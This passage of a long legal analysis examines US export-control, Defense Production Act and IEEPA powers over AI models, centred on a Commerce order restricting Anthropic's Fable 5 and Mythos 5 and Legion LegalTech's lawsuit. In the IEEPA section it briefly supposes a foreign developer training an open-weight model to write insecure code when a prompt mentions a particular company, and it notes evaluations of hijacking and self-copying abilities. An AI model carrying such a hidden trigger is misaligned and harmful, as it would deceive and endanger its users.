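The department also has a power that does not depend on an export. In the 2009 letter, BIS warned that a US person needs a licence to provide a service, even one outside the EAR, if they know it will directly assist certain missile work or the making of chemical or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowing.

ECRA also lets the government control what US persons do for foreign military, security or intelligence services. Under rules based on that power, BIS could bar Anthropic from serving Russian military intelligence without deciding whether access is an export. But Lutnick's order also covered customers with no connection to such services, and these rules would not reach them.

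Treasury sanctions reach services more directly. Harvard Law Review notes that the Russia sanctions already cover some "cloud-based services". But the Treasury acts under a statute about transactions, while the Commerce Department used one about exports, so the Treasury's power to restrict cloud services does not make them exports under ECRA.

### Six cases

The table gives the likely answer under the rules in force in December 2026, assuming that weights are technology. An export does not always need a licence, and most ordinary transfers of weights have not needed one since November.

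| Case | What the recipient gets | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee in San Francisco works with the weights file | The weights | Deemed export |
| A developer copies the weights to a server in Ireland | The weights | Export |
| A designer in Paris chats with the model | Answers | No export of the model |
| An Indian student on a visa chats with it in Ohio | Answers | No deemed export of the model |
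| A company in Shanghai sends millions of prompts to train an imitation | Answers, which it uses to train different weights | Probably no export of the model, but this is the closest case |
| A foreign user gets unpublished instructions for making a controlled missile part | Controlled technology | Export or deemed export of the instructions |

Giving a foreign employee access to a model's weights is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review. An employee who has the file and knows the architecture can run the model elsewhere, so it seems unconvincing to argue, as Anthropic could, that the file reveals nothing because a person learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. An employee who only has a pass to the building has potential access, and one who uses the same chat window as customers is in the same position as the student.

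Controlling the weights would therefore affect a developer's staff more than its customers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and would make it hard for American companies to attract foreign talent.

Sending a model's weights to a server in Ireland is an export, even if the developer owns the server. The developer may avoid an export if it only stores an encrypted backup there and meets BIS's conditions on end-to-end encryption. But the server normally has to decrypt the weights to answer customers. So the June order would have clearly applied to any new, usable copy that Anthropic sent abroad, even if the answers to its customers were not exports.

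The 2014 opinion is the best guide for the designer in Paris, since she sends data to a server and gets a result back. If the developer instead gave her an app that ran a small model on her phone, she would have the weights, and the developer would have exported them.

The department's case is weakest for the student in Ohio, because nothing leaves the country and he sees neither technology about the model nor its source code.

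In the case of the company in Shanghai, the department could make a stronger argument by claiming that the answers are technology for developing a new model, rather than relying on the original model. That might work for answers containing unpublished methods for training models. It works less well for a million ordinary conversations, which are useful to the company only as examples to imitate. If Anthropic knew that the customer was working for Chinese military intelligence, the controls on US persons' activities would be a firmer basis for stopping it.

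The missile instructions must be unpublished and the kind of information that the Control List entry covers. A summary of a public textbook would not qualify, even if it looked alarming.

It is also uncertain who the exporter would be. In a 2009 letter, BIS said a cloud provider is generally not the exporter when a user takes away data produced using its computers. An AI developer could argue that a model's answer is data of this kind, but it has a much weaker claim not to be the exporter, because its own model generated the answer, whereas the provider in the 2009 letter knew nothing about its customers' programs.

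The result may be different if the controlled information came from the customer. Suppose an American manufacturer uploads a controlled drawing, asks the model to translate the labels, and then lets a supplier in India download the translated drawing. Nixon Peabody discusses a similar case that doesn't involve AI and expects the government to hold the American company responsible.

### The Remote Access Security Act

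Congress has considered a bill that would let BIS regulate access directly. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities that the President can control and license under ECRA. Latham & Watkins set out its definition, which has four main parts:

- A foreign person gets access to an item subject to US jurisdiction, "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis".
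- They do so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- They are somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary determines that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

The definition does not mention a border or a release. If the Secretary made the necessary determination, the definition would cover both the designer in Paris and the student in Ohio, as long as the server was in a different place from the user. It might apply whether or not a model is an item, because a chat user's requests run on chips in a data centre, and chips are certainly items. A developer could reply that its customers have access to answers, not to chips.

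The bill would not restrict anything until BIS wrote rules on which items, users and uses need a licence. The Senate version mentions training AI models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights.

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and the full House passed Lawler's bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. In March 2026 the legislation was pending in the Senate Banking Committee, and in November WilmerHale still described it as a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current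 session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Part of the idea may become law through another bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. It includes language, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then. Such a provision would not settle whether a chat with a model in Virginia is an export.

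People draw opposite conclusions about current law from the Remote Access Security Act. Some conclude that BIS has no power over remote access, since otherwise the bill would be unnecessary. McCormick said of remote access to chips that BIS "has no authority to require a license". WilmerHale reports that the outgoing Congress described the bill as an expansion of statutory authority. BIS itself lobbied for the bill, but five months after the House vote Lutnick acted as if the department already had the power.

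The other conclusion is that the bill would only confirm a power that BIS already has. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear that cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law", and lawmakers often pass bills to remove doubt. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't change the meaning of ECRA, which Congress enacted in 2018. ECRA defines "export" only by what it includes, which leaves some room for activities it doesn't list.

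The view that BIS lacks the power has better support, mainly because BIS told companies from 2009 onwards that remote use was a service, and then supported a bill to change that position. The bill alone would be weak evidence, and its sponsors were talking about Chinese companies renting chips, so their remarks have little bearing on chatbots.

### Why nationality is hard to check

If access counted as an export, or if Congress gave BIS power over it, developers would need to know which of their users were foreign persons. Most online services don't know this and have had no reason to ask, given what BIS told the cloud industry in 2009. The word "negligent" in the Remote Access Security Act could make developers nervous about not asking.

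A user's internet address suggests their location but not their citizenship. A filter that blocks foreign addresses would let through a French tourist in New York and block an American in Paris. Users can also disguise their address with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere.

Documents are better evidence but still don't settle the matter. Someone with an Indian passport is a US person if they also have a green card or have received asylum. A driving licence usually proves neither citizenship nor immigration status. If someone's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is unclear, a company can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, but a sign-up page can't do that for millions of people.

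Many people use a model through a product run by one of the developer's customers. If an airline pays for access to a model and puts a chatbot on its website, the developer knows the airline but not the people using the chatbot. The developer could require the airline to check, but the airline would then have to demand proof of immigration status from people asking about lost luggage.

Even a small error rate would also affect many people on a large service. If a service with 200 million users correctly classified 99.9 per cent of them, it would still misclassify 200,000 people. Some would be Americans locked out by mistake, and some would be foreigners whose use might break the law.

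Companies have a similar problem with their own teams. Legion, a legal technology firm, said that losing access for its Canadian staff significantly affected its business, according to an article on Mondaq (2026). An American on such a team might lawfully use the model but be unsure whether to show a Canadian colleague the answer. Sharing an ordinary answer should be fine if only access to the model is controlled, but showing the colleague an answer that contains controlled technology could be a separate export.

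Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. The company would still have to verify that information and protect very sensitive records. When the department partly lifted the order on 26 June, it approved a list of organisations and included their foreign employees, which avoided most of this work.

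## Procedure, courts and free speech as limits on the power

Even if a court accepted the department's disputed claims that a model is an item under the EAR and that giving a foreigner access to it is an export, a developer could still challenge how the department reached its decision or argue that the order violated the Constitution. Congress has made procedural challenges unusually hard to win.

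### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the general rules for how federal agencies make decisions. Before issuing most regulations, an agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments. People harmed by a final decision can usually ask a federal court to set it aside, and the court will do so if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible explanation.

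In section 4821 of ECRA, Congress exempted export control functions from nearly all of this, including the comment requirement and the whole chapter on judicial review. It kept a few protections, such as the right to a hearing on the record before the department imposes a civil penalty. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, although ECRA keeps much licensing information confidential.

Because of the exemption, a bad explanation is not enough by itself to defeat an order under ECRA. This protects the June order at its weakest point. Under ordinary review, a judge could have asked why Lutnick restricted Anthropic's own Canadian staff when his stated concern was Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and could have set the order aside if the department had no good answer.

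Courts will still hear a claim that an official violated the Constitution, unless Congress has very clearly ruled that out. They will also hear a claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the power Congress gave him. *Dart v. United States* (1988) arose under an earlier export control law. A Commerce official had reversed an administrative judge's decision that had favoured an exporter, but the statute allowed him only to affirm, modify or vacate it. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the exporter, even though Congress had restricted judicial review.

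Few challengers have so clear a case. The same court requires them to show that the department plainly violated a specific and mandatory statutory command. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer argued that ECRA did not let the department put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The court found no violation obvious enough to justify an injunction. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

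A developer might seek ordinary review by arguing that the exemption covers only functions "under" ECRA, and that restricting something other than an export is not such a function. But if courts accepted this argument, any exporter could escape the exemption by claiming that BIS had misread the statute, and little of the exemption would remain.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued over the June order on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Lutnick is among the defendants and that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential".

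Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also argued that models are protected "informational materials". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case.

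The APA claim had to overcome the exemption. Legion had a better argument under ECRA, because BIS had told companies since 2009 that remote use was not an export. But ECRA's definition of "export" is open-ended, so the department could argue that its new reading was not plainly wrong. The informational-materials argument suited an ultra vires claim because section 4817 expressly forbids controls on such materials. Legion would still have had to persuade a judge that a working AI model belongs with the publications, films and artworks Congress listed.

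The government could also have questioned Legion's right to sue, because the order restricted Anthropic, and Anthropic itself switched the models off for everyone. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* describes the shutdown as voluntary "in a manner of speaking", since the company faced penalties. The objection looks weak because courts let plaintiffs sue over a third party's predictable response to a government order, and Legion's Canadian developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

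The department lifted the order on 30 June, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. A plaintiff can generally do this without a judge's permission if the government has not yet answered the complaint.

If Legion had continued its lawsuit, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute. But withdrawing a challenged decision does not always end a lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his case after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restore the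 licence requirement, which would have helped Legion. The government could have answered that any new order would depend on new facts, perhaps about a different model.

### The encryption cases

Export controls have faced a free-speech challenge before. In the 1990s the government required a licence to send encryption software abroad, and it treated posting the code online as an export. The State Department ran these controls until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over most of them.

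Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no meaningful judicial review.

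The majority limited its decision to source code and left object code undecided. The decision is also not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence, but not the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rule. The government would then have had to show that the harm it cited was real and that the rule would reduce it without restricting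 much more speech than necessary.

Another appeals court has rejected *Junger*. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) recounts how New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. The Third Circuit ruled against it on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause wrote in the court's opinion (2026) that the case "treads fresh ground" on protection for code.

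According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the courts disagree about when to consider what code does. By its account, the Sixth Circuit first treats code that communicates as speech, then asks whether its function justifies a restriction. The Third Circuit requires further evidence that the code is expressive before it applies the First Amendment at all. The company is asking the Supreme Court to review its case, so it has an interest in making the conflict look sharp. But Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) also reports that protection will depend on how expressive judges find the code. The Supreme Court docketed the petition on 12 August but had not yet decided whether to take the case, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

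### Are weights and answers speech?

A model's source code is similar to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, because people write it and others can learn from reading it. The weights are less similar, because nobody writes them number by number or can read an argument in them. Publishing weights does give other researchers something to study, which might satisfy the Sixth Circuit, but the Third Circuit would probably require more.

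The June order mainly kept people from the models' answers, which look much more like ordinary speech, but it is hard to say whose speech they are. Anthropic could argue that they are its own because it shaped them by choosing how to train the model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression. But Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the same would hold if a company left those choices to an AI system. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

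Customers may have the stronger claim, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Legion could have made that claim as an American company. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but those living in the United States do, so the Canadian engineer in San Francisco could have made the same claim.

The first of the government's two main replies is that it regulates what a model does, regardless of any message. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did when run. Similarly, if Mythos writes a working exploit that breaks into a hospital's network, the code's value as an explanation of network security will do little to protect it from regulation.

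The government's second reply is national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups even in peaceful activities such as petitioning the United Nations. In January 2025 it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, giving weight to the government's predictions about what China might do. In both cases Congress had passed a statute aimed at the particular danger, whereas Lutnick acted by letter under a general export law.

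These replies would probably justify requiring a licence for exploit code or for serving a foreign intelligence agency. They are much weaker grounds for requiring one when the hospital in Lyon wants help with its shift plan, or when an American company wants its Canadian developers to read the same answers as everyone else. The order also had the defects that troubled the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein*. It applied "until further notice", and ECRA leaves the recipient almost no judicial review.

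The department's best argument under export law is that the answers are themselves controlled technology. But this argument would make its free-speech problem worse, because the answers are written information. The order would then require permission before communicating, the kind of requirement challenged in Bernstein.

### Does a power this large need clear words?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used provision to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious partly because the agency claimed to have found a new power in an old statute, and partly because Congress had considered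 similar programmes and declined to enact them.

The June order fits that pattern fairly well. BIS had disclaimed power over remote use for 17 years, and Mayer Brown regards the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs new authority. A power to decide which AI models any foreigner may use would affect hundreds of millions of people and much of the software industry. The department could point out that the order covered only two products from one company and lasted less than three weeks, but the order's legal theory would apply equally to every model and most cloud software.

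The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held by six votes to three that IEEPA, which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine and stressed that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, also in the majority, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

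The decision helps a developer less than it first seems to, because tariffs are taxes, while Congress told the President in ECRA to restrict exports for security reasons. The argument for deference is that foreign threats change faster than statutes, so Congress writes these laws broadly and expects the executive to fill them in. That is a good reason to let officials decide which countries are dangerous or which chips matter, but a weaker reason to let them decide what "export" means, since that does not depend on secret intelligence. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. It also told them to give more weight to a reading the agency has held consistently, which in BIS's case is the one Lutnick abandoned.

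The APA exemption complicates this argument too. IEEPA has no such exemption, so the companies that fought the tariffs did not need to prove a plain violation. A developer challenging an order under ECRA would argue that the department needs clear statutory language to support it, and the department would respond that the developer must prove a clear violation. The Supreme Court has not said which rule prevails when a statute is ambiguous.

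A developer that defeated an order under ECRA could still face a similar one under a different statute, as the tariff dispute shows. Massachusetts and other states say in a later complaint that the administration imposed new tariffs under a different trade law, that the trade court found those illegal too in May 2026, and that an appeals court stayed the ruling in June. In July the administration announced tariffs on nearly all goods under yet another law.

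### Private letters and fair treatment

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, described the case as a test of whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). She was speaking for her client, but Just Security similarly objects that one-off private directives leave the industry and the public unable to tell what threat the government is addressing. It adds that the government's silence encouraged speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.

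The Constitution's guarantee of due process may give a company some of the protections that ECRA withholds. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but that the government did not have to reveal classified material. Anthropic could argue that it was owed at least as much before losing two products. The department would reply that Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That reply does not fully cover the June order, because Anthropic in practice also lost its American customers.

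The government has a reasonable case for speed and secrecy. If someone finds a way to get working cyberweapons out of a public model, a public comment period would show attackers where to look and give them months to find it, while a letter can reach the company the same afternoon. Secrecy can also protect the company, which may not want competitors to know about a weakness in its product.

Both reasons, speed and secrecy, weaken with time. The need for speed may justify sending the letter on a Friday evening without a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the department published no reasons in the 18 days before it lifted the order. There was little left to keep secret once Anthropic had announced the order and Bloomberg had published the letter on 16 June. The shutdown also interrupted work that might have helped. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body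 that tests frontier models, was evaluating the models when it lost access.

BIS could reduce the unfairness by making such a letter expire after, say, 30 days unless the department gives the company its unclassified evidence and hears its reply. It could also require another department's agreement before any renewal, since letters need no interagency review, according to Under Secretary Kessler's testimony. The first letter could still go out as quickly as it does now under both changes.

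### Why a company may comply

Anthropic sued the Pentagon over the supply chain label in March 2026. According to Beck, an editor at the legal publication *Lawfare*, its claims included retaliation for the company's views, lack of due process and failure to follow the procedure set by Congress. The procedural claim relied on the APA, but ECRA bars most of such a claim against an export control order.

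A company that wants to challenge an order also has to decide whether to obey it in the meantime. If it keeps serving foreign users and then loses, it faces penalties for each violation, and its executives could face criminal charges if prosecutors show that they acted wilfully. If it obeys and sues, it loses sales until a judge acts. A judge can suspend an order within days, but would have to override a national security finding on very little evidence, some of it possibly classified.

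Negotiating was quicker than suing, and Fable 5 was available again after 19 days. A lawsuit might also have hardened the officials' position, and Anthropic would have needed the same department to approve any licence. The company said it was "grateful to the administration" while Legion was suing over the same order.

When a company sensibly decides not to sue, the department's legal theory remains untested in court. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that he sued because the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI. But a customer has less evidence than the company that received the letter, and less reason to continue a lawsuit once its service returns.

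## Commerce's powers over company information, foreign technology and cloud customers

The dispute with Anthropic depended on what counts as an export, but some of the Commerce Department's other powers do not. The department can demand information from American companies and block dealings in technology from hostile countries. In January 2024 it also proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Each of these powers can affect AI developers, but none lets the department simply forbid an American company to launch its own model in the United States.

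### Compulsory surveys

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

BIS mostly uses this power to survey one industry at a time about its staff, suppliers, finances and research. On 16 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would ask about 500 manufacturers what was holding back 3D printing in defence production. Newsroom America files the announcement under the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer a compulsory survey can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. A large AI developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the prison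 term seriously.

President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. He told the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September, it proposed a rule that would replace this single survey with regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

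### The 2024 reporting proposal

Under the proposed rule, a company or individual would have had to notify BIS of either of two activities, or of plans to begin one within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training.

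BIS counted one multiply-accumulate step as two operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision, so a cluster would have crossed the second threshold at roughly 50,500 of these chips. A developer training with 16-bit numbers would have needed about 101,000 to cross it. A cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a reportable training run in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or just under 12 days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum speed throughout, though real training runs are slower.

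The duty applied to American citizens, green card holders and companies, and to anyone else located in the United States. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would together spend about 5,000 hours a year responding. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

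Notifications were due every quarter. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- the company's current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them
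- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help people without state backing make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Fable 5 could therefore have qualified because of its underlying abilities, however well its classifier blocked dangerous requests.

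The proposal asked companies for test results but did not expressly require them to run any tests. A developer that had not tested its model for biological risks could have said so. That answer would have been useful to BIS, but it would not have shown whether the model was dangerous.

The timetable also made the reports a poor way to control a launch. A company could have decided on 1 May to train a model, finished on 25 May and launched it in June. Its next notification would have been due on 15 July, and its answers to BIS's questions could have arrived in mid-August, two months after the launch. Most frontier training takes longer to plan, so BIS would usually have had earlier warning, but the rule gave it no power to delay the launch.

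BIS would have needed another power, such as its power to send is-informed letters, to act on a worrying answer. The Act prohibits publishing or disclosing confidential answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

BIS justified the reports by their value to the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether attackers could disable them. This is a good reason to ask about a model that may end up in a missile launcher, but a weaker one to demand quarterly safety tests on a consumer chatbot for years, which looks more like regulating a product than studying an industry. BIS could reply that the Act counts homeland security as part of national defence, and that the government has to prepare for enemies who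 use the same models. The courts have not settled the question.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and it appears to have gone no further. The revocation cancelled Biden's instruction to collect the information but left the statute and the 2012 delegation in place, so BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without finishing the rule.

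### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

BIS can demand this information only while the Defense Production Act is in force, and Congress has been renewing the Act for months at a time. It lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few sections that never expire, but the power to demand information is not among them.

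Congress later extended the Act to 30 September 2026. The August text of a temporary funding bill, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers the signed version extended.

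The power to compel answers therefore expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The Act also lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. The government could use this to get a model, or computing power to run it, before other customers. Keeping the model from those customers would be much harder to justify. The President may control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only if it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and if the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A developer can easily copy a model, so scarcity would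 be hard to show, although the chips needed to run it may well be scarce. The House bill would narrow the power further by limiting it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

### Blocking technology from foreign adversaries

The department can stop some technology deals under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets the President declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling leaves this power largely untouched, because the act expressly allows the President to "prevent or prohibit" transactions.

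In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873 on information and communications technology and services. It lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit anyone under American jurisdiction from buying, importing, installing or using such technology if it was designed, developed, made or supplied by a company owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

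The Secretary must consult other departments. In a case against a particular company, BIS makes an initial decision, gives the parties a chance to respond, and then bans the transaction, allows it or allows it with conditions. This gives a Chinese supplier a clearer right to answer the government's case than Anthropic had before the June order took effect.

BIS first used the order to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it prohibited the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already in use. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives frequent updates from its maker, so Russia could in theory have forced Kaspersky to put harmful code on American machines. In January 2025 BIS issued a broader rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The rule applies to software from model year 2027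 and to hardware from model year 2030.

The same reasoning could apply to a Chinese chatbot whose American users send their questions to servers in China. A Chinese company supplies the service and receives Americans' information, which Chinese authorities could demand. The company could also change the model without its users knowing. This is the kind of transaction the order was written for, but the department would still have to show that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

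Open-weight models are harder to restrict. If a hospital in Ohio downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the file does not by itself send patients' questions to China. The developer might still have trained the model to misbehave in certain circumstances, such as by writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular company. BIS would need evidence of this, or at least good reason to think it likely, because a model's Chinese origin satisfies only the condition about who made it. A ban would also be difficult to enforce once thousands of people had copied the file.

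Executive Order 13873 could apply to an American launch in one situation, where the product is built on a foreign adversary's technology. If a start-up in Texas downloaded a Chinese model, trained it further and sold the result as its own product, the department could prohibit the start-up from supplying it on the grounds that it still contained technology developed under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The more of the model the start-up had rebuilt and tested, the more easily it could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

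These powers do not help the department control a model that Anthropic built in California. Executive Order 13873 does not cover Anthropic's technology, even when the company sells to a customer in Moscow, because Anthropic is not under a foreign adversary's control. Harvard Law Review considered the order as a possible basis for the June restrictions and called it "even shakier" than the export rules, partly because Trump designed it for technology entering the United States.

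The President could write a new order under IEEPA that targeted foreign customers of American models. That might avoid the argument over whether access is an export, since IEEPA covers many kinds of transactions. The order would not stop a company from selling to Americans in deals where no foreigner had an interest, and the statute's protection for information would be an obstacle.

### Informational materials

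Congress amended IEEPA in 1988 to stop presidents from using economic sanctions to block books, films and other works. The exemption, often called the Berman Amendment, now prohibits the President from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, in any format. Its listed examples include publications, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. The exemption excludes material covered by espionage law and some export-controlled items.

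Federal judges have already relied on the exemption to block the department's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In 2020 Trump issued an order against TikTok that built on the emergency in Executive Order 13873, and the department announced restrictions that would have removed the app from American app stores. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania found that the department was probably regulating, at least indirectly, the videos and other material that users exchanged with people abroad. The later TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld, did not depend on IEEPA.

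The maker of a Chinese chatbot could make a similar argument, because the chatbot sends Americans written answers, and people ordinarily call writing information. The government's best reply is that the chatbot writes each answer only after the user asks for it. The Treasury has long interpreted the exemption to cover only works that are complete at the time of the transaction, so an American publisher may import a finished Iranian novel but may need permission to commission a new one. That interpretation would probably leave the chatbot's answers unprotected, though a court might find it too narrow, because the statute bars even indirect regulation.

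Weights have the opposite difficulty. The file is complete before anyone downloads it, but it resembles a publication much less than a written answer does. A judge might regard it as a digital machine part. The department drew a comparable line in the Kaspersky case, where it banned the security software but exempted training and threat reports that were purely informational or educational. A model does not fit neatly into either category because it is a working program that produces information.

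These limits may help explain why the department has acted cautiously against Chinese models. In March 2025 Reuters reported that Commerce bureaus had told staff not to use the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model on government devices. In September 2025 the Commerce testing centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. The department can restrict its own devices and publish evaluations without Executive Order 13873, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have used the order to ban any Chinese AI model.

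Some members of Congress wanted the department to use the order more, but for other products. In the October 2025 letter discussed at Kessler's hearing, four committee chairmen asked BIS to use these powers, according to S&P Global.

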